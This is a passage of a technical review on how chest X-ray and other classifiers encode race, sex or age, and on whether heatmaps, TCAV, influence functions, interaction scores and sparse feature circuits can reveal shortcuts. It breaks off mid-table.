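| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Recognizing objects in ordinary photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on ordinary photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it couldn't have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. (A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted the model to learn.) Yet its general-purpose features were as useful for predicting race as the disease model's features. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network learned about race from disease training. The disease model could still use race, since a network can start with features that reveal race and then learn to use them in diagnosis.

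The same problem affects more recent evidence. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their reports instead of disease labels. On 480 X-rays, a linear probe identified whether the patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, did little better than chance at identifying race. The comparison favors the model, because the probe learned from labeled examples and the radiologists had no practice. The photograph network in the table also scored 0.78, although on different patients.

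On 666 CheXpert X-rays, CheXzero's rates of missed diagnoses differed more between groups than radiologists' rates did. But the race comparison may rest on very few people. About 5% of the full dataset's X-rays are from Black patients, so a sample of 666 with the same share would include about 36. On a Spanish dataset, CheXzero's miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

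Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoding of demographic information might cause these gaps, but they didn't test this by removing the information. They did add it to the model's text prompt, for example by mentioning that the patient was female. This reduced the gaps for some conditions, including lung opacity, but not for pneumonia.

### Balancing the test set

Unequal error rates can also come from differences between the patients in each group. Glocker and colleagues examined this for the label "no finding", where a false positive means the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. They chose a cutoff that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. For Black patients, the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital.

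But the Black patients were younger on average than the others, and the groups had different rates of disease. Glocker's team therefore resampled the test sets, drawing some patients more than once, so that the racial groups were equal in size and matched for age and disease rates. The false positive rate for Black patients fell to 20% on CheXpert and 21% on MIMIC, so much of the apparent bias had come from the makeup of the original test sets.

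The gap for pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, didn't go away. On CheXpert, the model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after.

Resampling can't correct wrong labels. If doctors had missed effusions more often in Black patients, those mistakes would still be in the balanced data. Resampling also can't establish whether the model uses race. A gap between groups could remain even if the model didn't use race, because effusions were smaller or harder to see in one group. A model can also use race in ways that leave no gap.

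Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied resampling to a model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays in a companion study, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. Classifiers built on this model performed 10.7% to 11.6% worse than average at detecting effusion in Black patients. The pretrained model's disease-related features differed by race or sex in 10 of 12 comparisons, versus 4 of 12 for an ordinary disease model. Larger differences in the features went with larger gaps in performance, but a study of only two types of model can't show that one caused the other.

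### Training on disease, race and sex together

To look for a connection inside the network, Glocker and colleagues trained one network with separate heads for disease, race and sex. It detected disease about as well as the disease-only network, so being trained to predict race didn't help it detect disease. A probe recovered race much less well from the disease-only network than from the joint network, with an average AUC about 0.17 lower. This makes it less likely that the two detected disease equally well because the disease-only network already had all the racial information it could use.

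They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a network's activations vary most. In the joint network, the first direction mostly tracked sex, the second tracked disease, and the third and fourth tracked race. Because these directions are always at right angles, Glocker's team took the fact that disease and race fell along different ones as a sign that the network's disease and race features were largely unrelated. In the disease-only network, they saw no obvious pattern for race.

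This reasoning has a gap, because the disease head can give weight to the race directions as well as the disease direction, even though they are at right angles. In statistical tests, effusion scores for Black patients had a different distribution from those of the other groups, which hints at something of this kind. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but said their method could miss weak relationships.

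### Strengthening and weakening the encoding

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed how strongly a network encoded an attribute and measured whether this made its errors more equal or less equal. Their definition of a shortcut had to work for age, which is a real risk factor for many diseases, so they counted an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it affected fairness without considerably improving performance.

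Their method adds a head that predicts the attribute and shares its earlier layers with the disease head. During training, they multiply the attribute head's effect on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative one pushes the network to discard it. They trained 125 versions of each model, using 25 factors with five random starts each, and checked whether the versions with stronger encoding were less fair.

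They tried this first on age and pleural effusion, in data where patients with effusion were about three years older on average than the rest. By leaving out some patients, they made one training set in which the difference was about 11 years and another in which the ages were about the same. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less equal error rates:

| Training data | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
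|---|---|
| Age difference of 11 years | 0.67 |
| Original data | 0.22 |
| Balanced ages | −0.12 (not significant) |

How strongly a model encoded age wasn't enough to predict how fair it was. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of patient age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% per decade after training on the data with the large age difference.

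Brown and colleagues tested a model that detected enlarged hearts in Black and White patients from CheXpert. They deliberately varied how strongly the model encoded race, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the strength of the encoding and the model's unfairness. Some versions were fairer than the original model without being less accurate. This is better evidence that the model used race than a probe can give, because changing the encoding also changed the pattern of errors.

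However, pushing a network to discard race may also make it discard information correlated with race, such as the patient's position, which could be what changes the errors. The test also shows only whether a training setup tends to produce a shortcut, not how large the shortcut is in a particular model. Its results can also depend on small differences. The researchers counted a correlation of 0.22 for effusion as clear evidence of a shortcut, but not a correlation of 0.18 for acne and age in a skin-disease model, because it wasn't statistically significant.

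### Whether fairness carries over to new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same relationship in a much larger set of models. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.82 for age and "no finding". The correlations don't show that the encoding causes the gap, because a training setting might affect each separately.

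Several training methods could close the gaps on MIMIC. Ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts had a difference of 20 percentage points in missed diagnoses between the youngest and oldest adults, and some methods removed it with little change in AUC. However, for "no finding", fairer models tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match the actual rates of disease.

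The improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, fairness on MIMIC only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere. One model trained on CheXpert had almost equal error rates for men and women there, but on MIMIC the rate at which it wrongly classified sick patients as healthy was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. A likely reason is that a model can equalize errors by adjusting its scores to fit one hospital's patients, and that adjustment is wrong for a hospital with different patients.

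Yang and colleagues tested how to choose a model when developers have data from only one hospital. Across 42 tests on outside data, they got fairer results by picking the model that encoded the demographic attribute least than by picking the one with the smallest fairness gap on the original hospital's data. This supports reducing the encoding, but mostly for age and sex, because only two of the datasets they used, MIMIC and CheXpert, recorded race.

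The 2026 experiment by Sutariya and Petersen gives a more mixed picture for race. They trained disease models on MIMIC and tested them on CheXpert:

| Images | AUC of race probe | Average racial difference in diagnostic AUC | Overall diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.078 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.068 | 0.738 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.079 | 0.696 |

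Cropping reduced both the encoding and the racial difference. Masking reduced the encoding more but left the difference unchanged, and it made the diagnoses less accurate.

### Subtracting race from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared encoding with use for 24 patient attributes, including race, sex, age and various diseases. They used 230,697 MIMIC X-rays and six pretrained networks. Their method, called residualization, has four steps:

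1. Run the X-rays through a network without changing its weights, and record the last layer's activations, X.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from the attribute a. Call the predictions X̂(a).
3. Subtract the predictions: X̃ = X − X̂(a).
4. Train one linear classifier to detect a medical finding from X and another to detect it from X̃. The loss of accuracy is the "dependence" on the attribute:

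dependence = AUC(X) − AUC(X̃)

Suppose an activation averages 5 for White patients and 3 for Black patients. Residualization shifts each group's activations so that the averages match, but each patient stays the same distance from their group's average. A linear classifier can no longer use the difference between the averages.

The researchers repeated this for ten findings. The table shows averages for some of the attributes:

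| Attribute | AUC of linear probe | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to recover, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure, which was harder to recover, had a much larger effect. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding in the patient data explained about half of the variation in dependence, and how strongly the networks encoded the attribute explained very little more. That makes sense, because training rewards a classifier for using information that helps predict the label, regardless of how easy that information is to recover.

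Kim and colleagues also measured the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups. Removing race barely changed the gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. It increased to 0.079 when they also removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation. They conclude that linear information about race doesn't cause the gap.

But there may have been little systematic gap to remove. Averaged over the findings, the AUCs for the four groups were all between 0.752 and 0.767. The larger figure comes from subtracting the lowest group's AUC from the highest separately for each finding, and that difference is positive even if chance alone determines which group comes last. The researchers acknowledge that noise in the smaller groups contributes to the difference.

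### What the linear test can miss

After residualization, a small neural network could still predict race from the activations with an AUC of 0.91, and sex with an AUC of 0.97. The two-coin example shows how this can happen. Each coin has the same average whether Z is 0 or 1, so residualization would leave the coins unchanged.

Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by using a nonlinear method to erase five of the attributes. Erasing race or sex again had the smallest effect, about a fifth as large as that of erasing heart failure, so the ranking doesn't seem to be an artifact of the linear method.

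A more important limitation is that the six networks stayed frozen, so the experiment tested what a new linear classifier uses. Four of the networks had been trained only on general, non-medical collections of images and captions. Hospitals commonly use networks whose earlier layers have also been trained for diagnosis, and those layers could combine race with signs of disease before the last layer. The researchers leave open whether their results would hold for such networks.

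Retraining the classifier can also hide some of the original's reliance on race. The new classifier might make up for the lost information about race by relying more on signs of heart disease. The AUC would then hardly change, which would show only that the classifier could do without race.

Finally, AUC is not very sensitive to the kind of bias that matters here. Suppose a model separates patients with and without effusion equally well in both races, with an AUC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores. A fifth of the patients are Black, and effusion appears in 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients', as in the MIMIC data. Suppose the model also lowers every Black patient's score by 0.3 standard deviations because effusion is less common among them. This raises the overall AUC by only 0.004, so removing race would lower it by the same small amount. But with these lowered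 scores, a cutoff that misses 20% of effusions in White patients would miss 29% of those in Black patients. The AUC within each race would still be 0.80, so comparing the two AUCs would show no gap.

Glocker and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data. On MIMIC, their model's AUC for effusion was slightly higher for Black patients (0.91) than for White patients (0.89), but it detected 79% of effusions in Black patients and 84% in White patients. This shows that similar AUCs can coexist with unequal rates of missed disease. It doesn't prove that the model lowered scores because of race, since the difference in detection could have other causes.

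### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. On MIMIC, a race probe scored 0.64 in Sutariya and Petersen's study and 0.83 in Kim and colleagues' study. The lower score comes from a test set in which each racial group had the same number of cases of each disease, and from training on only one X-ray per patient, taken from the front or back. The networks and racial categories also differed, so neither score describes chest X-ray models in general.

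Brown and colleagues found that encoding race affected the fairness of a heart-size model, while Kim and colleagues found that race contributed almost nothing. The definition of use matters more for this conflict, because Brown's team looked for unequal errors and Kim's team looked for lost accuracy. As the effusion example shows, a model can depend very little on an attribute and still make errors that differ greatly between groups. Kim's figure for race is also an average over ten X-ray findings, only a few of which were strongly associated with race, so the average could hide a larger effect on one diagnosis.

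In 2024, Yang and colleagues linked the encoding of race to unfairness, but in 2026 Kim and colleagues found no such link for the use of race. The studies probably differ because of how they tested for a link. Yang's team compared many models trained for the same task, while Kim's team compared six pretrained networks whose dependence on race ranged only from 0.0011 to 0.0018. With such a narrow range, Kim's team had little chance of detecting a relationship between dependence on race and the racial gap, even if one exists.

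A more decisive experiment would be to take a network fully trained for diagnosis and remove both linear and nonlinear information about race from its activations, leaving the rest of the network and the cutoff unchanged. Researchers could then compare how many diagnoses the network missed in each group before and after the removal.

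## Image models with planted shortcuts: do standard explanations reveal them?

Nobody knows how much a given chest X-ray model depends on race, so when a method finds little dependence, researchers can't tell whether the result is correct or the method missed something. They can instead build a model with a known flaw and test whether the method detects it. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three common kinds of explanation for image models this way.

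Explanations of this kind already had some well-known successes, such as showing that a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them. But in most of these demonstrations, the researchers already knew or suspected what the shortcut was. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would help someone who had no idea what to look for, as is usually the case for an auditor searching for a composite proxy.

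### Planting the shortcut

They trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to identify dog breeds. In each task, they added an artifact to the training images of one class (pre-puberty, for the hand X-rays). The artifact was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

They then checked that the network relied on the artifact by adding it to images that the network had not classified as pre-puberty and counting how often the answer changed to pre-puberty. They counted a network as relying on the artifact if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every artifact and class.

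### Heatmaps

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to a particular output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues tested four methods:

- **Input gradient** measures how quickly the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- **SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added (50 copies in this study).
- **Integrated Gradients** adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image.
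- **Guided Backpropagation** discards negative values at each hidden unit while computing the gradient.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results of two methods on the hand X-rays. The "ideal" heatmap highlights the artifact and nothing else:

| Heatmaps compared | Integrated Gradients, tag | Integrated Gradients, blur | Guided Backpropagation, tag | Guided Backpropagation, blur |
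|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network and ideal, on images with the artifact | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and normal networks, on clean images | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Flawed and normal networks, on images with the artifact | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

If an image contained the tag, the flawed network's heatmap highlighted it fairly well. The heatmaps did much worse with the blur, though it is unclear how much worse, because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. A heatmap shows only where the important pixels are, so even a perfect one would have highlighted the background without indicating that the blur mattered.

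On clean images, a high score means that the flawed network's heatmaps look normal and so don't reveal the flaw. Guided Backpropagation scored high. Integrated Gradients produced heatmaps that differed more between the two networks, but that wouldn't necessarily help an auditor, who has no normal network to compare with the flawed one. Two normal networks that started from different random weights might also produce different heatmaps.

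The heatmaps also raised false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, the input gradient's similarity to the ideal heatmap was 0.76 for a normal network and 0.71 for one that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. A better test is to add or remove the tag and check whether the network's answer changes, but someone must first suspect the tag.

### Concepts and training examples

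TCAV, which stands for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test for the tag, the user collects images with and without it and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, h, at some hidden layer. So far, this is a linear probe. TCAV then treats the classifier's weights as a direction, v, and calculates how the score for class k would respond to a small step in that direction:

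sensitivity = ∇ₕ fₖ(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept to avoid mistaking a chance result for a real one.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. The researchers also tried TCAV with only six clinical concepts, the regions of the hand that a radiologist examines to judge bone age. The scores did not differ significantly between normal and flawed networks, so a user who hadn't thought to test for the tag would have seen nothing wrong.

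A method called ACE cuts images into segments and tests those, so that people don't have to choose the concepts. In the experiments, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks training examples by their effect on a particular test image. Influence functions estimate how the loss on the test image would change if a training example counted slightly more:

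influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training example)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated it for linear models they had trained to imitate the networks.

When the test image had a tag, the flawed network's most influential training examples more often had tags too. But a user would have to choose a tagged test image and notice the pattern. One common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the test image's true class, rose in flawed networks, so someone who relied on it could have become more confident in a network because of its flaw.

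### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
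|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the flawed model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the flawed model a 3 and the normal one a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have created some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, which is true if "effective" means leading people to reject the model.

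### A classifier that reads the explanations

People may also miss evidence that the explanations contain. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) checked for such evidence by replacing the person with a classifier. For each artifact, they used simple computer-generated shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to identify, from a single explanation, which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is chance.

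The artifacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise spread over the whole image. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three:

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even when it was given only heatmaps for clean images from classes that had never had the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in these heatmaps.

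They also criticized the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial heatmaps for a simple task, pure noise scored 0.97 against the ideal, almost as high as the 1.00 for perfect heatmaps. Scores from different kinds of explanation also can't be compared, because each kind needs its own measure of similarity.

This is good evidence that heatmaps can contain signs of a shortcut that people overlook. It doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 140 networks already known to be flawed or not, and the flawed ones all had the same artifact as those in the test. An auditor would have to guess what the shortcut might be before training such a classifier, so the results of the two studies are compatible.

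### Searching without a suspect

Several newer methods look for patterns across a whole dataset, so the user doesn't have to pick the right image. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups similar heatmaps. One group might contain horse photographs in which the network relied on a copyright tag in the corner. A person still has to look at the groups and decide which ones reveal a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on small datasets in which nearly every image followed the misleading pattern, and found that it struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. These weaknesses also limit attempts to repair a model, because many repair methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut.

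*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. This method should work best when the shortcut stays in one place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies how a trained model's reliance on shortcuts varies from image to image. One of the shortcuts planted in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) is a color cast over the entire image, so there is no specific region for a heatmap to highlight.

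Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model that produces a picture of what it has learned about each disease. After its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the text was clearly visible in the picture for that condition, so nobody had to choose a tagged X-ray to find it. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for edema, which the developers attributed to a correlation between the two conditions. But the method works only for models built this way, and a shortcut such as a blur would be harder to spot than text.

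*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for describing possible shortcuts in words. It isolates the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, has several audio-language models describe them, and uses a large language model to list the concepts that recur. A person then only has to recognize a suspicious item on the list, which is much easier than thinking of it unprompted. The list can include only what the audio models can detect and name, so it might miss something like a faint difference between microphones.

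### Why scores for single inputs miss combinations

Every artifact so far is a single feature that someone could in principle notice. A composite proxy is harder to find because its parts may look harmless, and their individual scores may be a poor guide to their combined effect.

Shapley values are a popular way to calculate such scores. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that input is revealed, across every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. While an input is hidden, the calculation averages the output over the values that input could have.

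In the two-coin example, the output is 1 when the coins A and B differ and 0 when they match. Suppose both coins are 1:

| Inputs revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 |

Revealing A first changes nothing, and revealing it second lowers the output by 0.5. The average is −0.25, and by symmetry B also gets −0.25. The interaction term measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

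interaction = 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5

An auditor who saw only the Shapley values would learn that both coins matter, but not that they matter only together. When both coins are 1, a model that calculates 1 − 0.5A − 0.5B also outputs 0 and gives each coin a Shapley value of −0.25. But its interaction term is zero, and it doesn't test whether the coins differ.

Other attribution methods can do worse. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) applied Integrated Gradients to a network that computes this function, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. The scores for (1,1) were the same as for the baseline. In the two-coin network, both scores would be zero, and an auditor would conclude that neither coin had any effect, because the output rises to 1 halfway along the path from (0,0) to (1,1) and then falls back to 0.

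### Scoring interactions

Janizek and colleagues' solution, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores. It measures how much input j affects the importance of input i. With x′ as the baseline, the score for two different inputs is:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The integrals run from 0 to 1, and the second derivative is taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). Since max(0, x) is made of straight lines, its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. In the two-coin network at (1,1), each coin gets about +0.35 by itself, and the pair gets about −0.35, counted twice, once for each order. These values sum to zero, which matches the change in output, and the pair's values now show the interaction.

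The method scores only pairs of inputs. Janizek and colleagues found that it was slower than other methods for small numbers of inputs but scaled better. They estimated that a Shapley-based alternative would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so even a small image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels.

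Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, doesn't need derivatives or any other access to the inside of the model. It replaces inputs with baseline values and compares four outputs:

strength = [f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)]²

It calculates this once with all the other inputs present and once with all of them at the baseline, then averages the two results. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. For images, Tsang and colleagues first group the pixels into regions, which keeps the number of pairs manageable.

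Archipelago gives each group a separate contribution score, which is the output with only that group present minus the baseline output. For the two coins at (1,1), the interaction strength is (0 − 1 − 1 + 0)² = 4, but the contribution is 0 because the output equals the baseline output. An auditor who looked only at the contributions would miss the combination.

SPEX and ProxySPEX look for larger combinations among hundreds of inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, hide many different subsets of the inputs and record the outputs. They then write the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of inputs. A term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of the inputs in its set are present. The two-coin function is especially simple in this form:

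output = 0.5 − 0.5 × (−1)^(A+B)

The two coins share one term, and neither has a term of its own. SPEX assumes that only a few terms matter and uses a technique from error-correcting codes to find them without trying every set. It can fail when many terms matter.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explained a model's outputs as well as SPEX did, with about a tenth as many runs of the model. It needs fewer runs because it also assumes that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs. The method trains a sum of small decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

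The number of model runs grows much faster with the number of inputs for Archipelago than for SPEX. With 100 inputs, Archipelago needs about 10,000 runs to search for pairs, and SPEX needs about 20,000 to find sets of up to five. With 1,000 inputs, Archipelago needs about a million, while SPEX's formula implies only about 30,000. Checking every set of five among 100 inputs would mean examining 75 million sets.

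ProxySPEX's assumption is a problem for proxies like the one in the two-coin example. Neither coin alone helps predict the output, so a decision tree that chooses one split at a time doesn't improve its predictions by splitting on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when large interactions occur without smaller ones among the same inputs. Real composite proxies may be easier to find, because each input often carries some information about the attribute by itself.

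### What the interactions have revealed

The result closest to a composite shortcut comes from a puzzle that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading *away* from the five people on the track. There was no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. If so, several ordinary words had combined into a signal for that puzzle.

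Other findings show models combining inputs in sensible ways. Janizek and colleagues found that a language model that correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while a simpler network that misclassified it had mostly negative interactions. In a question-answering task with 128 sentences, SPEX's top three-way interaction was between the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

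Researchers can also score interactions among things other than inputs. Butler and colleagues looked for sets of training images that affected a prediction more together than separately. An ordinary ranking of training examples would miss these sets. They also treated a language model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) as inputs, and found that interactions within a layer mattered more in the later layers.

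### What an interaction score leaves out

An interaction score shows that some inputs work together, but not what their combination represents. When Tsang and colleagues applied Archipelago to a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the method tended to pick out interactions around the large blood vessels near the heart. The network might have been responding to a sign of the disease, the patient's age or how the patient was standing, and the scores can't distinguish these explanations. In the trolley example, Kang and colleagues could interpret the four words only because they already knew the puzzle.

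Under the definition of proxy use for decision trees, an interaction score is evidence of influence, but an auditor still has to measure association. An auditor with labels for the protected attribute could calculate the combination's value for many people and check whether it tracks the attribute, but without labels someone has to guess whether it does.

Interaction scores can also miss a composite proxy. The crime-rate regression added up its terms, so every interaction was zero, even though 58 of its inputs formed a close proxy for race. Interactions are also zero in a model that adds up many weak cues. Scores for single inputs don't solve the problem, because each cue may contribute very little.

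Janizek and colleagues note that other researchers have manipulated models so that scores for single inputs hide what the models depend on, and they think their own method is probably vulnerable too. They give the example of a lender who wants to hide that its model depends on race or gender. They recommend that an impartial auditor produce the explanations.

### Ranking internal units by influence

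An auditor can look inside the network for a single number that already combines the inputs, instead of asking which inputs interact. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method for this. The team included Datta and Fredrikson, who had worked on proxies in decision trees. The method ranks a layer's hidden units by their effect on the output, then identifies what the most influential ones respond to.

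They split the network at a chosen layer into h, which turns an image x into activations z, and g, which turns those activations into an output. The influence of unit j is the average rate at which the output changes with its activation:

influence of unit j = average over x of ∂g/∂zⱼ, at z = h(x)

The user chooses which images to average over and which output to explain. The output can be a comparison, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". When Leino and colleagues made this comparison in VGG16, a standard image network, and highlighted the pixels that most affected the top-ranked unit, they usually saw the car's roof. The roof is a sensible way to tell the two apart, and nobody had to name it as a concept beforehand.

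To check the rankings, they kept only the highest-ranked units in a layer of 4,096 and switched off the rest. They then measured how many images of a class the reduced network recognized, and compared this with a network reduced by keeping the most active units instead:

| Class | Full network | Most influential units | Most active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
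| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

None of these networks gave false positives. As few as 1% of the units could match the full network when they were chosen by their influence on the answer, but at least half were needed when they were chosen by activity. A unit can be very active without affecting the answer, so a unit's strong response to women's faces, for example, wouldn't show that the network used gender.

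When used to search for proxies, the method can miss a unit that raises the output for some people and lowers it equally for others, because averaging cancels the two effects. It also ranks units one at a time. In the two-coin network, h1 has an influence of 1 and h2 of −2, so both would rank as important, but the ranking wouldn't show that the protected attribute lies along the direction h1 − 2·h2. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, are meant to find such directions automatically.

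## An occupation classifier that relied on gender in biographies

A sparse autoencoder can help researchers find an unwanted feature in a network without having to guess what it is first. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this on a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They examined the internal features that affected its answers and switched off those unrelated to occupation. This removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender.

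### Labels that fit two explanations

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset that labels each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues used only professors and nurses, and trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. On this training set, a classifier that uses gender makes no more mistakes than one that uses profession, so the training labels can't be used to tell which one it has learned. Most methods for removing a shortcut need some examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as male nurses.

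The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues ran each biography through the model, averaged the activations of its second-to-last layer over all the words, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier's answers matched people's professions 61.9% of the time and their genders 87.4% of the time. For male professors and female nurses, an answer matches both or neither, while for male nurses and female professors, it matches exactly one. The figures therefore imply that the classifier was right about 99% of the time for the first group, who fit the training pattern, but only about a quarter of the time for the second.

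### Three concepts in two activations

Inspecting hidden units one at a time wouldn't have helped much, because a single unit rarely has a clear meaning. One of the units with a large effect on this classifier responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but also to capital letters and numbers. Marks and colleagues couldn't tell whether the unit had more to do with gender or profession.

A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, by giving each concept its own direction. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three concepts:

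| Concept | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
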